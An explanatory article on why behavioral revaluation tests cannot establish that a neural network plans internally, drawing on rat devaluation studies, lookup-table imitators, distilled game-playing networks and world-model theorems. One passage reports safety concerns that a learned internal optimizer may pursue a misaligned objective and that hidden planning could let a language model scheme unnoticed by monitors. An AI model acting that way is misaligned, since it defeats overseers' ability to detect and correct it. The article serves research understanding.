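# Limits of behavioral tests for inferring hidden planning in neural networks

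## What is internal planning, and how do revaluation tests look for it?

Internal planning is choosing an action by forming possible courses of action, predicting their consequences and comparing them before acting. Behavior does not show this process directly, whether the agent is a rat, a person or an artificial neural network, so researchers have long tried to infer it from the agent's choices. One of their main tools is the revaluation test. The experimenter changes a reward, or the result of an action, in one part of the agent's world, then looks at the agent's choices in other parts before it has had a chance to relearn them there. A planner should change those choices at once, because it recomputes them from what it now knows.

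Such a test is weaker evidence about planning than it seems, because a network can choose as a planner would without comparing plans, and a network that does plan can fail if its model of the world is wrong or outdated. Researchers have found both cases in tasks from neuroscience and in deep reinforcement learning, which raises the question of what evidence besides behavior could show that a network plans.

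### States, rewards and values

Most research on the question borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. At every moment the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze. It takes an action, and the environment returns a reward, which may be zero, and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim of learning, as Jensen (2023) defines it in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, is a policy that maximizes the expected total of discounted reward. Discounting means that a reward counts for less the later it comes: each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1. If r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after and so on, then the value of a state under a given policy is the average,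 over everything that might happen from there, of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, 10 steps from exit T1 at one end and 10 steps from exit T2 at the other. It picks a direction and keeps walking. T1 gives a reward of 4, T2 gives a reward of 2, and there are no other rewards. The discount factor is 0.97. The agent receives the reward on the tenth step, so the reward is discounted nine times. The route to T1 is worth 4 × 0.97⁹ = 3.04 and the route to T2 is worth 2 × 0.97⁹ = 1.52, so the agent should go to T1. The rewards and discount factor come from *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a revaluation test for artificial agents with two such exits.

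### Learning with and without a model

An agent can learn to go to T1 in two different ways. In model-free learning, the agent stores a value for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the value of the action it just took toward the reward it received plus the discounted value stored for the state it reached. On the first walks, only the last square before T1 acquires a value, which approaches 4. Over later walks, the values spread back along the corridor until the start has a value of 3.04 for one direction and 1.52 for the other. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call this caching. The cached value summarizes long-run reward but doesn't record what the reward was or where it came from.

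Model-based learning uses a world model, which is information inside the agent that predicts what follows an action. In the corridor, the model would contain the layout and the two rewards. The agent then derives its actions from the model, for instance by following each possible sequence of actions forward and adding up the predicted rewards. This is called tree search because the possibilities branch. Model-based learning needs less experience, since one visit to an exit is enough to record its reward. It also needs more computation, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. Practical planners therefore often stop the search at some depth and, as Jensen describes, use cached values beyond that point.

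Both labels describe how an agent is trained, but people easily mistake them for descriptions of what the trained agent does. In Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton proposed in 1991, the agent learns a world model and uses it to generate imagined experience, from which it learns ordinary cached values. Training relies on the model, but the trained agent only looks up a cached value when it chooses an action. Researchers call this background planning, to distinguish it from the decision-time planning that revaluation tests look for. Conversely, training without a world model could produce a network that has learned to predict and compare courses of action in its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs.

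A trained agent that does no planning when it acts has an amortized policy, which is a mapping, learned in training, from what it has seen to an action. The word "amortized" comes from work on Bayesian inference, and Beren Millidge's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) applies it to AI agents, contrasting amortized with direct optimization. Direct optimization, in Millidge's sense, computes a solution for each new situation as it arises. Amortized optimization learns beforehand to map situations to solutions, which spreads the computation used for learning over all the later uses, each of which takes little more. Many systems mix the two. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, uses learned estimates of good moves and positions to guide a tree search.

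### Does planning need simulation, or only foresight?

In classical AI, planning means searching through a space of states for a path to a goal. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) treats "planning" and "search" as synonyms within that tradition. In reinforcement learning, the term usually also implies that the search runs on an explicit world model.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) questioned this usage in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They had trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step of computation to the next, on puzzles such as Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), learned by model-free training and had no component built for planning. It could still solve levels it had never seen, and it solved more of them when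 it had extra time to compute before its first move. Guez and colleagues objected that the usual definitions of planning emphasize the mechanism ("the explicit look-ahead") over its effect ("the foresight"), and they asked how to describe a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They measured planning purely by behavior, through an agent's ability to generalize across a vast range of situations, learn from little data and benefit from extra thinking time.

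That definition is sensible for someone who wants capable agents, but it doesn't help explain how an agent makes its choices, since it counts the perfect imitator as a planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which later looked inside a DRC agent, uses an intermediate definition. Under it, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. This definition concerns the internal process but drops the requirement for a separate, explicit world model, leaving open how the agent predicts consequences. The hardest part of planning to establish is internal search, in which the network generates and compares several candidate courses of action in its own activations.

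Research on language models often defines planning differently. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ascribe planning to a model if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" meets this definition if a representation of "accountant" causes it to write "an" rather than "a", and then "accountant". The definition does not require the model to compare "accountant" with other words, so a network could satisfy it without any internal search. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses similar criteria and distinguishes implicit planning, whose representations are in the hidden activations, from explicit planning, which the model writes out.

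Work in neuroscience gives another reason not to equate planning with stepping through alternatives. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, Kris Jensen and colleagues have proposed that a brain could infer the future the way it fills in the hidden part of a half-covered object, from partial input and knowledge of what tends to follow what. Such a circuit might settle on a good sequence of actions without examining each rejected one. Researchers could agree on every fact about the circuit and still disagree about whether it plans, if they define planning differently.

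### Two levers, two foods

The classic revaluation test is outcome devaluation. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard design. A rat learns to press two levers, each delivering a different flavor of pellet. The experimenter then devalues one flavor in a different setting, for example by pairing it with illness. When the rat returns to the levers, it can press either one, but neither delivers food. A rat that presses to get a particular pellet should now avoid the lever that used to deliver the devalued flavor, while a rat that presses because pressing was rewarded in the past should treat the levers alike.

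The rat gets no food during the test because, if it received the devalued pellet after each press, it could lower its cached value for that lever by ordinary trial and error, and the experimenter could no longer tell the two explanations apart. The second lever helps rule out a general loss of appetite, which would make the rat press both levers less.

Researchers can devalue a food through satiety as well as illness. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* describes a study by Balleine and Dickinson in which rats ate freely of one of two foods and then clearly preferred the action that had earned the other. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes to fill up on one flavor of a liquid food before the test. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for than after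 filling up on another.

Animals do not always pass revaluation tests. According to Daw and colleagues, moderately trained rats press a lever less after its food is devalued, but extensively trained rats with one lever and one food keep pressing as before. Rats trained on two actions for two foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits, also stay sensitive however long they train, while rats with lesions in the prelimbic cortex lose the sensitivity even after moderate training. Daw and colleagues explained these results with two controllers in the brain, one that searches a tree of outcomes and one that looks up cached values, with control going to whichever is less uncertain at the time.

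The case for planning here is an argument by elimination. A cached value for pressing a lever contains nothing about pellets, so an illness suffered elsewhere cannot alter it, yet the rat's pressing changed. The rat must therefore have combined a prediction of what the lever delivers with the current value of that food. This is a good argument against plain caching, and Akam and colleagues call devaluation the traditional gold standard for it. But they take it to demonstrate only a simple forward model that predicts the specific outcome of an action. With two levers there is very little to search, and the test does not show that the rat compared sequences of actions. The two-step task, which has become a popular substitute, relies on the same distinction between model-based and model-free behavior. It involves choices in two stages and yields many trials per subject.

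### The corridor after the change

Suppose two agents know the corridor well and both go to T1. One plans with a world model. The other keeps a table with a separate cached value for each square. T1's payoff now drops from 4 to 1. The experimenter places each agent three steps from T1 and lets it walk there repeatedly until it has learned the new payoff, keeping it away from the rest of the corridor. The experimenter then returns each agent to the start.

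Only the payoff at T1 has changed in the planner's model. At the start, the planner follows both routes forward in the model, calculates a value of 1 × 0.97⁹ = 0.76 for T1 and 1.52 for T2, and switches to the route to T2. It does this without having walked from the start to T1 since the payoff there changed.

The caching agent has correct values for the three squares nearest T1: 1 on the last square, then 0.97 and 0.94 on the two before it. The next square back still has its old value, 3.65, and the start still has 3.04, because the agent updates a square's value only when it passes through that square. So the agent compares 3.04 with 1.52 and heads for T1.

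| Agent at the start | Estimate for T1 | Estimate for T2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, before the change | 3.04 | 1.52 | T1 |
| Planner, after the change | 0.76 | 1.52 | T2 |
| Caching agent, after the change | 3.04 | 1.52 | T1 |

Even if the caching agent completely replaces the old number at every update, each walk corrects only one more square. The start gets its new value on the seventh walk, so the agent turns round on the eighth. Some model-free methods learn faster by passing a correction back over many squares at once, but they still need at least one walk from the start. A revaluation test is designed to detect this delay.

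The planner in the example is ideal. Van Seijen and colleagues describe such an agent as one that can accurately predict observations and rewards for any hypothetical sequence of actions, and that repeats its reasoning with the latest version of its model every time it acts. Real planning agents fall short of this in various ways.

### Three claims about an agent that passes

An agent that turns around at the start of the corridor has adapted as a planner would. The test establishes this claim about behavior for the situations the experimenter tried. The claim that the agent contains a world model is about information, and it means that something inside the agent predicts where steps lead and what reward each exit gives. The claim that the agent searches this model when it acts is about computation.

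An agent can adapt like a planner without having a world model, and it can have a world model without searching it, though people often conflate the three. A Dyna agent, for example, contains a model that it does not consult when choosing an action. An agent can also search a faulty model thoroughly and adapt badly. Van Seijen and colleagues designed their test to identify model-based behavior "regardless of what the method does internally", and they acknowledge that very different internal processes can generate similar behavior.

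AI safety researchers care about internal search largely because of an argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar candidates for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Being an optimizer, they write, is "not a property of its input-output behavior". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer already did the search. A trained network may be like the bottle cap, or it may run an optimization process of its own, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may then differ from the one that guided its training. An agent trained in mazes where every door was red might have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and among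 blue doors and red objects it could competently pursue the wrong target. Millidge adds that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behavior, while an amortized policy is likely to stay near it. Hanna and Ameisen warn that unspoken planning could let a language model scheme without alerting the systems that monitor it. Yet Hubinger and colleagues also grant that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective, so proving that a network does no internal search would not by itself show that the network is safe.

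## Can any finite set of revaluation tests be passed without planning?

Yes, for any finite set of revaluation tests, some possible agent makes the same choices as an ideal planner on every test without ever comparing two courses of action. The short proof doesn't show how large such an agent would have to be or whether training would ever produce one, and most of the serious objections concern those two points.

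### Matching a planner on finitely many choices

An agent's history is everything it has observed, done and received so far. Two identical copies of an agent that go through the same history end in the same state and choose in the same way, so an agent is a function that takes a history and returns an action. This is true even if the agent keeps learning during the test, because its initial weights, learning rule and history determine its current weights. If the agent chooses partly at random, the function returns a probability for each action.

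A finite set of tests contains a finite number of choices, say m. Each choice comes at the end of some history, so the experimenter observes the function only at m histories, h₁ to hₘ. The experimenter could record an ideal planner's action at each of these histories and build a second agent that stores the histories and actions in a table. The second agent looks up its current history, takes the stored action if it finds one and goes left otherwise. It passes every test in the set that the planner passes, without predicting or comparing anything.

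Two entries are enough for the corridor test. One gives the action "toward T1" for the history up to the last choice before the change. The other gives the action "toward T2" for a history that ends with several rewards of 1 at T1 and a return to the start.

A larger table can also pass when the experimenter chooses each test in light of the agent's earlier answers, provided there are finitely many possible tests and answers at each step. All the ways the experiment could go then form a finite tree, and the table can hold the planner's action at every branching point.

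The argument constructs an agent to pass a given set of tests, not a single agent that passes every test anyone might devise later. The table with m entries may well fail one further test, though a table with m + 1 entries would pass it. Guez and colleagues, who define planning by its effects, could accept this and reply that the table is a bad planner because it generalizes so poorly. On their definition, the argument shows only that passing finitely many tests cannot guarantee good choices elsewhere. If planning is a process inside the agent, even testing every possible history would not be enough, because two agents could make the same choices in all of them and still differ in whether they plan.

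### Any choice is best under some model

Failed tests are just as inconclusive. Suppose an agent returns to the start of the corridor and walks to T1, although T1 now gives a reward of 1 and T2 gives a reward of 2. The agent could equally well be relying on a stale cached value or planning flawlessly with a wrong model, and many wrong models would lead it to T1.

| What the planner's model contains | Value of T1 | Value of T2 | Choice |
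|---|---|---|---|
| The true layout and payoffs | 0.76 | 1.52 | T2 |
| The old payoff of 4 at T1 | 3.04 | 1.52 | T1 |
| T2 at a distance of 40 steps, not 10 | 0.76 | 0.61 | T1 |
| A closed passage on the way to T2 | 0.76 | 0 | T1 |

The same method can make a planner follow any rule that assigns one action to each state, however foolish. The planner's model only has to predict a reward of 1 whenever the agent follows the rule and 0 whenever it doesn't. With a discount factor of 0.97, following the rule forever is worth 1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + …, or 33.3. Breaking it only on the first step lowers the total to 32.3, so the planner will follow the rule. An experimenter who somehow knows the agent's rewards can exclude this model, but the last two rows of the table show that errors about the layout are enough to produce the failure.

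Decision theorists have long known that one can fit beliefs and desires to behavior in this way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that one may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random, though acting at random requires neither.

Most of these models are contrived, especially the one with the invented rewards. But the one with the stale payoff is realistic, since planning agents in deep reinforcement learning do fail revaluation tests because their learned models adapt slowly or wrongly. A failure counts against planning only to the extent that the experimenter has other reasons to think the agent's model is accurate and the agent searches it well enough.

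### Moore's machines and Block's conversationalist

Edward Moore proved a more general result in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. He considered machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine receives an input symbol, emits an output symbol and moves to another state, and the experimenter sees only the inputs and outputs. Moore showed that, for any machine and any experiment on it, other machines would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some further experiment. One way to build such a machine is to add a counter to the original that changes its behavior after the first experiment ends.

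Moore also found that if a machine has at most a known number of states, and can get from any state to any other, a finite experiment can determine how it will respond to all future inputs. But machines that work differently inside can give exactly the same responses, and no experiment on inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses a machine of this kind to argue against the view that intelligence is a capacity for sensible behavior. Block's target was a version of the Turing test in which a judge converses with a hidden machine by typing for an hour. People can type only a finite number of conversations in that time, so Block imagines programmers who list all of those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations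 that begin with everything typed so far, picks one and types the next sentence from it. The machine can answer anything sensibly, but Block holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

The argument also applies to inputs other than typed words. Block argues that an intelligent being could have eyes that deliver pictures made of a finite number of black and white dots, so it could receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time. An artificial neural network also can receive only finitely many sequences of inputs in a given time, because a computer stores its inputs in a finite number of bits.

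Block's argument depends on the intuition that looking up answers is not intelligent, which some readers do not share. The parallel argument about planning needs no such intuition. If planning means forming and comparing courses of action, then an agent that only looks up its next action does not plan.

Block's machine would be absurdly large. Block estimates that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. Allowing 100 sentences for an hour's conversation gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. Block replies that the size doesn't matter, because a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is logically possible. That is a fair reply when the target is a definition, but the size of the imitator matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether a particular trained network plans.

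### How large does the imitator have to be?

In a grid of 100 squares, an experimenter might control k local features, each of which can be set independently to one of two values, such as a door that is open or closed. An agent that knows the current settings needs one action for every square under every combination of settings, so the full table has 100 × 2ᵏ entries. With four directions to choose from, each entry takes two bits.

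| Number of two-valued changes (k) | Entries in the table | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 bytes |
| 10 | 102,400 | 26 kilobytes |
| 20 | about 105 million | 26 megabytes |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 28 petabytes |

A brute-force lookup table needs little storage to pass the tests that researchers usually run, which change one or two things. It becomes impractical somewhere between 20 and 50 independent changes. This range overstates what a table can handle, because it assumes that the agent has already reduced its history to its current square and k remembered facts.

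But imitating a planner can take much less memory than a table. In the corridor, a full table for the 19 squares between the exits would have 38 entries, but one remembered bit is enough. The agent sets the bit when it receives a reward below 2 at T1, and it walks toward T2 if the bit is set and toward T1 if it isn't. This matches the ideal planner on every square, including the start. Before the change, even an agent one step from T2 does better to turn round, since 4 × 0.97¹⁸ = 2.31 is more than 2. After the change, even an agent one step from T1 does better to leave, since 2 × 0.97¹⁸ = 1.16 is more than 1.

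Larger problems can also have short rules. Suppose the 100-square grid contains 20 dishes, each full or empty, and the best action is always to walk towards the nearest full one. For each square, the agent can store a list of the dishes in order of distance, with the direction to take towards each. This requires 2,000 dish names and 2,000 directions, plus 20 bits to record which dishes were empty when the agent last saw them. At each step, the agent goes down the list for its square and follows the direction beside the first full dish. The full table for the same problem has 105 million entries.

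Going down a list of dishes could be called a small search, since the agent considers destinations one after another. But it never predicts what would happen on the way to any of them, and whoever or whatever drew up the lists had already found the routes. The example suggests there is no sharp line between a table and a search. As an imitator gets smaller, it has to work out more when it acts, and at some point people will disagree about whether to call that planning.

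### Do limits on memory rule out imitators?

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a short conversation would expose it. He reasons that a judge who picks questions at random can infer from a sample of answers how the machine would do on all possible questions, and that a machine that has memorized answers to a fixed fraction of those questions needs storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

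Shieber then asks how long the conversation must be before the memory no longer fits in the universe. A deliberately high estimate of the universe's capacity is 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible conversations of some 670 characters, or about 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute. Even if the capacity were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger than the estimate, the conversation would only have to run to about 800 words, or under five minutes.

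The same reasoning works for revaluation tests. A grid of 20 by 20 squares, with a full or empty dish on every square, would need a complete lookup table of 400 × 2⁴⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹²³. No physical agent could hold that table, since the more careful estimate Shieber gives for the capacity of the universe is 10¹²⁰ bits. If an agent chooses well in a large random sample of these grids, it isn't looking its answers up one by one.

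A limit on storage does not exclude the rule of the nearest full dish, whose lists take up about 220 kilobytes for 400 squares and 400 dishes. Shieber's argument excludes memorization, and Shieber claims only that this defeats Block's objection to the Turing test, leaving room for other objections. Block had already described an imitator with modest storage, a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body to work out what the person would type. Its program does not grow with the length of the conversation, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. A limit on storage does not exclude this computer either, whether or not Block is right that it would not be thinking.

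### Do random tests rule them out?

An experimenter can also draw tests at random and use the results to put an upper limit on the failure rate. If an agent failed 1% of such tests, the chance that it would pass 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. After 300 straight passes, the experimenter can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Shieber makes a similar calculation for conversations. If a machine answers at least 75% of a random sample of 100 sensibly, the chance that it could handle less than half of all conversations is at most about 1 in 500, and that chance falls exponentially as the sample grows.

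These figures hold for the distribution the experimenter drew the tests from. Suppose the experimenter runs 300 tests, each time setting a random new payoff between 0 and 4 at T1, letting the agent discover it and returning the agent to the start. The agent with one bit passes every time, and it is correct to conclude that it rarely fails tests of this sort. If the experimenter then closes the passage to T2 while the payoff at T1 is 1, and shows the agent the closed passage, a planner will settle for T1, but the agent with one bit will keep walking into the barrier. A second bit, recording whether the passage is open, would fix that failure and leave others.

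Shieber notes that a judge can do much better than random sampling by choosing each new test to exploit what the previous ones revealed. Experimenters should do this, because varied, adversarial tests quickly eliminate simple rules. But eliminating a rule shows only that it does not produce the agent's choices. Even if the agent passed every test in the distribution, it could have made its choices by any method that gives the right answers.

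### Do hard problems require search?

Some planning problems seem too hard for a quick rule to solve. Sokoban, for example, belongs to a class of problems called PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists believe that the time needed to solve the worst problems in this class grows faster than any polynomial in their size. If so, a network that performs a fixed number of operations per move cannot solve Sokoban levels of every size.

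This reply is weaker because it relies on levels of every size. Complexity theory describes how the work grows as problems get larger without limit, but an actual test uses levels of a particular size. There are only finitely many ten-by-ten Sokoban levels, so some fixed circuit solves them all, and the theory does not establish how big that circuit has to be. Block made a related point about the proposal to call a system intelligent only if it averts the exponential explosion of search. People may not qualify if this means avoiding the explosion altogether, since human thinking may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. But if postponing it is enough, some version of the lookup machine may qualify too.

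A problem with a large tree of possibilities can still be solvable without search. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With ten heaps of up to 1,000 objects, there are about 10³⁰ positions. Yet a player can find a winning move, if there is one, without considering any replies. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and moves so that every column contains an even number of ones. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, or 011, 100 and 101, only the middle column is odd, and the winning move is to take two objects from the heap of 3. If someone adds one object to the heap of 5, the winning move becomes taking one object from the heap of 3. As in a revaluation test, a change in one place has altered the right choice in another, and the rule gives the new answer immediately. The rule works for any number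 of heaps of any size, so even infinitely many tests would not distinguish a player who uses it from one who searches the whole tree.

Nim is unusual in having a simple rule that finds winning moves without search, and it would be surprising if Sokoban had one. Search is therefore a more plausible explanation of success on hard and varied problems, because the alternatives are harder to imagine, but this doesn't rule them out.

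### Planners distilled into policies

Engineers regularly train networks to imitate planners. In this procedure, called distillation, they run a planner on many situations, record what it does and train a network to give the same answers directly. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes the use of distillation as part of training the Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose network learned to predict the moves that its own tree search preferred. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with tree search and 3,055 when the network chose moves without it. The lower rating was only slightly below that of an earlier version of AlphaGo that did search and had beaten a professional player.

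In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict how the chess engine Stockfish 16, which uses search, evaluates moves in positions from 10 million games. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the best. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by recalling stored positions, because chess games soon reach positions that are in no database.

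A distilled network is compact and generalizes well, so it imitates a planner far better than any table does, but the imitation is imperfect. AlphaGo Zero is rated more than 2,000 Elo points above its bare network, so a tester who picked hard enough positions could tell them apart, and Ruoss and colleagues found that their network did not fully match Stockfish. These cases also do not prove that a network can play like a planner without searching internally. Distillation removes the search program that ran outside the network, but the network may have learned to look ahead within its own layers because that helped it predict the planner's moves. Even the engineers who trained the network need to look inside it to find out.

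### What behavior can prove

Richens and colleagues proved that behavior can establish that an agent has a world model. Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states do not change over time, and the agent can see which state it is in. It receives a goal as an instruction, such as "reach this state, then that one", and picks its actions without randomness. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent may fall short.

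Under these assumptions, someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate the environment's transition probabilities. If P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.06. Making the goals a hundred times deeper lowers this bound to 0.006.

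The method infers a probability from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose that a step to the right on a slippery square succeeds with probability 0.8. The experimenter gives the agent two goals, and the agent chooses one with its first action. Both goals require it to try the step 100 times. The first requires at most k successes, and the second requires more than k. For k = 60, a competent agent will choose the second goal, because more than 60 successes are almost certain. For k = 95, it will choose the first. As the experimenter raises k, the agent switches near 80, which shows that the probability is about 0.8. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at a fairly small set of such goals.

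Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the recovered model's average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

If an agent pursues only goals that it must achieve on the next step, its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities. For rare transitions, the method's error can be large compared with the probability, so an agent can satisfy the theorem without knowing much about them. Revaluation tests also differ greatly from these bets. A rat at a lever, or a network trained on a single reward, does not accept arbitrary instructions, and a handful of changed rewards covers very few of the goals used in the proof.

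Later work loosens some of the original assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chooses between the two sides of every bet by coin toss achieves at least half of the best possible success rate and reveals nothing. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with competence on average. To do well on suitable bets, an agent must distinguish in memory between histories that lead to different predictions. When each bet is only on which of two outcomes is more likely, agents with different predictions can behave identically. For example, an agent that gives an event a 60% chance and one that gives it a 90% chance will both bet on it. Bets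 with varying thresholds reveal the difference.

A lookup table can imitate any planner on finitely many tests. This is compatible with the theorem that gets from behavior to a world model, because the theorem covers the table as well. A table that lists the right answer to every bet about the slippery square switches from one goal to the other near k = 80, so anyone who reads it can work out that the step succeeds about 80% of the time. The table therefore contains the model, although acting from it involves no prediction. *General agents contain world models* states explicitly that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The term "world model" is loose enough to allow this. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers apply it to everything from video generators to learned simulators,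 and even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model.

Cifuentes shows how little planning the bets can require. In the version of the proof for agents that cannot fully see their state, the best way to pursue either goal is to move at random after the first action. The agent only has to reason about that first action, using arithmetic to decide which goal is likelier to come about by chance. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent also had to reach its goals quickly. It does fail if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state of the world, since an agent that sees nothing could then be optimal without knowing anything about its environment.

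The theorem's method also recovers the environment's true probabilities, which may differ from the agent's predictions. A planner whose model wrongly places T2 40 steps away can fail at too many goals for the theorem to apply, however carefully it searches. Richens and colleagues show that the method can recover such a mistaken model if the agent is assumed to act almost optimally according to it. But that assumption already grants that the agent has a model and that its choices fit it closely.

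## How do agents without lookahead pass the two-step task?

Neuroscientists have used the two-step task for more than a decade to separate planning from habit. But several agents that never look ahead make the choices that researchers took as a sign of planning. Some of these agents are simple enough to write out in full, and recurrent neural networks may learn similar strategies.

### Common and rare transitions

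Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced the task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), which tested 17 volunteers. On each trial, a volunteer chose between two options, A and B, and then landed in one of two second-stage states, marked by different colors, say green and yellow. Option A led to green 70% of the time and to yellow 30% of the time. Option B did the reverse. In each state, the volunteer chose between two further options, each of which paid money with some probability. These four payout probabilities drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so the volunteers had to keep learning throughout the 201 trials. The 70% and 30% transition probabilities never changed.

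A rare transition works like a miniature revaluation test, because a reward found in one place should alter a choice made in another. Suppose every option currently has a value of 0.5, and the volunteer picks A, lands in yellow by the rare route and wins. A plain model-free learner credits A, since A came before the reward. If it moves each value halfway toward the outcome, A rises to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5, so it picks A again. A planner raises its value for yellow to 0.75 and then works out the options from the transition probabilities:

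value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner switches to B, the usual way to reach yellow.

The standard analysis measures the stay probability, or how often a subject repeats its first choice on the next trial. A reward raises this probability in a plain model-free learner whether the transition was common or rare, while in a planner it raises the probability after a common transition and lowers it after a rare one. Statisticians call the planner's pattern an interaction between reward and transition, because the effect of one depends on the other.

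The volunteers showed both the general effect of reward and the interaction. A hybrid model that mixed model-free and model-based values fitted their choices best, with a median weight of 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the model-based ones. Daw and colleagues concluded that people take the transitions into account. The interaction does exclude a learner that only credits the option it chose, but it is evidence of planning only if nothing else would produce it. The general effect of reward is ambiguous too, since a planner that selects whole sequences of actions can look model-free on this task, as Morris and Cushman (2019) explain in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*

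### How well planning pays

Planning brings almost no extra reward in the original task. Akam and colleagues simulated a planner and a plain model-free agent, each tuned to maximize reward. The planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and the model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for an agent that always chose at random. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found the same lack of benefit across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness in choice.

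Planning gains little extra reward in the original two-step task, which makes the task hard to use with animals because they tend to give up on demanding strategies that gain them little. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a reduced version in which planning gains more. It has only one option in each second-stage state, and the common transition happens 80% of the time. One state gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The planner got a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%. An agent that always knew which option was better would get 68%, so the planner was close to the maximum.

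These changes also created regularities that an agent can use without planning. They even caused a plain model-free agent to show the interaction.

### A model-free agent with a planner's signature

The model-free agent in these simulations ignores transitions when it learns and only moves the value of the option it chose toward the outcome. Yet in the reduced task, it was more likely to repeat a rewarded choice after a common transition than after a rare one. Akam and colleagues traced this to the values the agent already had when the trial began.

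Suppose green is currently the good state, so A is the correct choice. The probabilities of the four events then depend heavily on whether the agent chose correctly.

| Event | Chance after A (correct) | Chance after B (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 64% | 16% |
| Common transition, no reward | 16% | 64% |
| Rare transition, reward | 4% | 16% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 16% | 4% |

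A reward after a common transition is four times as likely following a correct choice as following an incorrect one. After a rare transition, the ratio is reversed. The agent usually chooses correctly when its values strongly favor the correct option, and it makes most of its mistakes when the two values are close. So if a reward followed a common transition, the agent probably started the trial with a strong preference and will repeat its choice. If the reward followed a rare transition, the agent probably started with a weak preference and is more likely to switch. The transition is therefore correlated with the agent's preference before the trial, even though it had no effect on what the agent learned.

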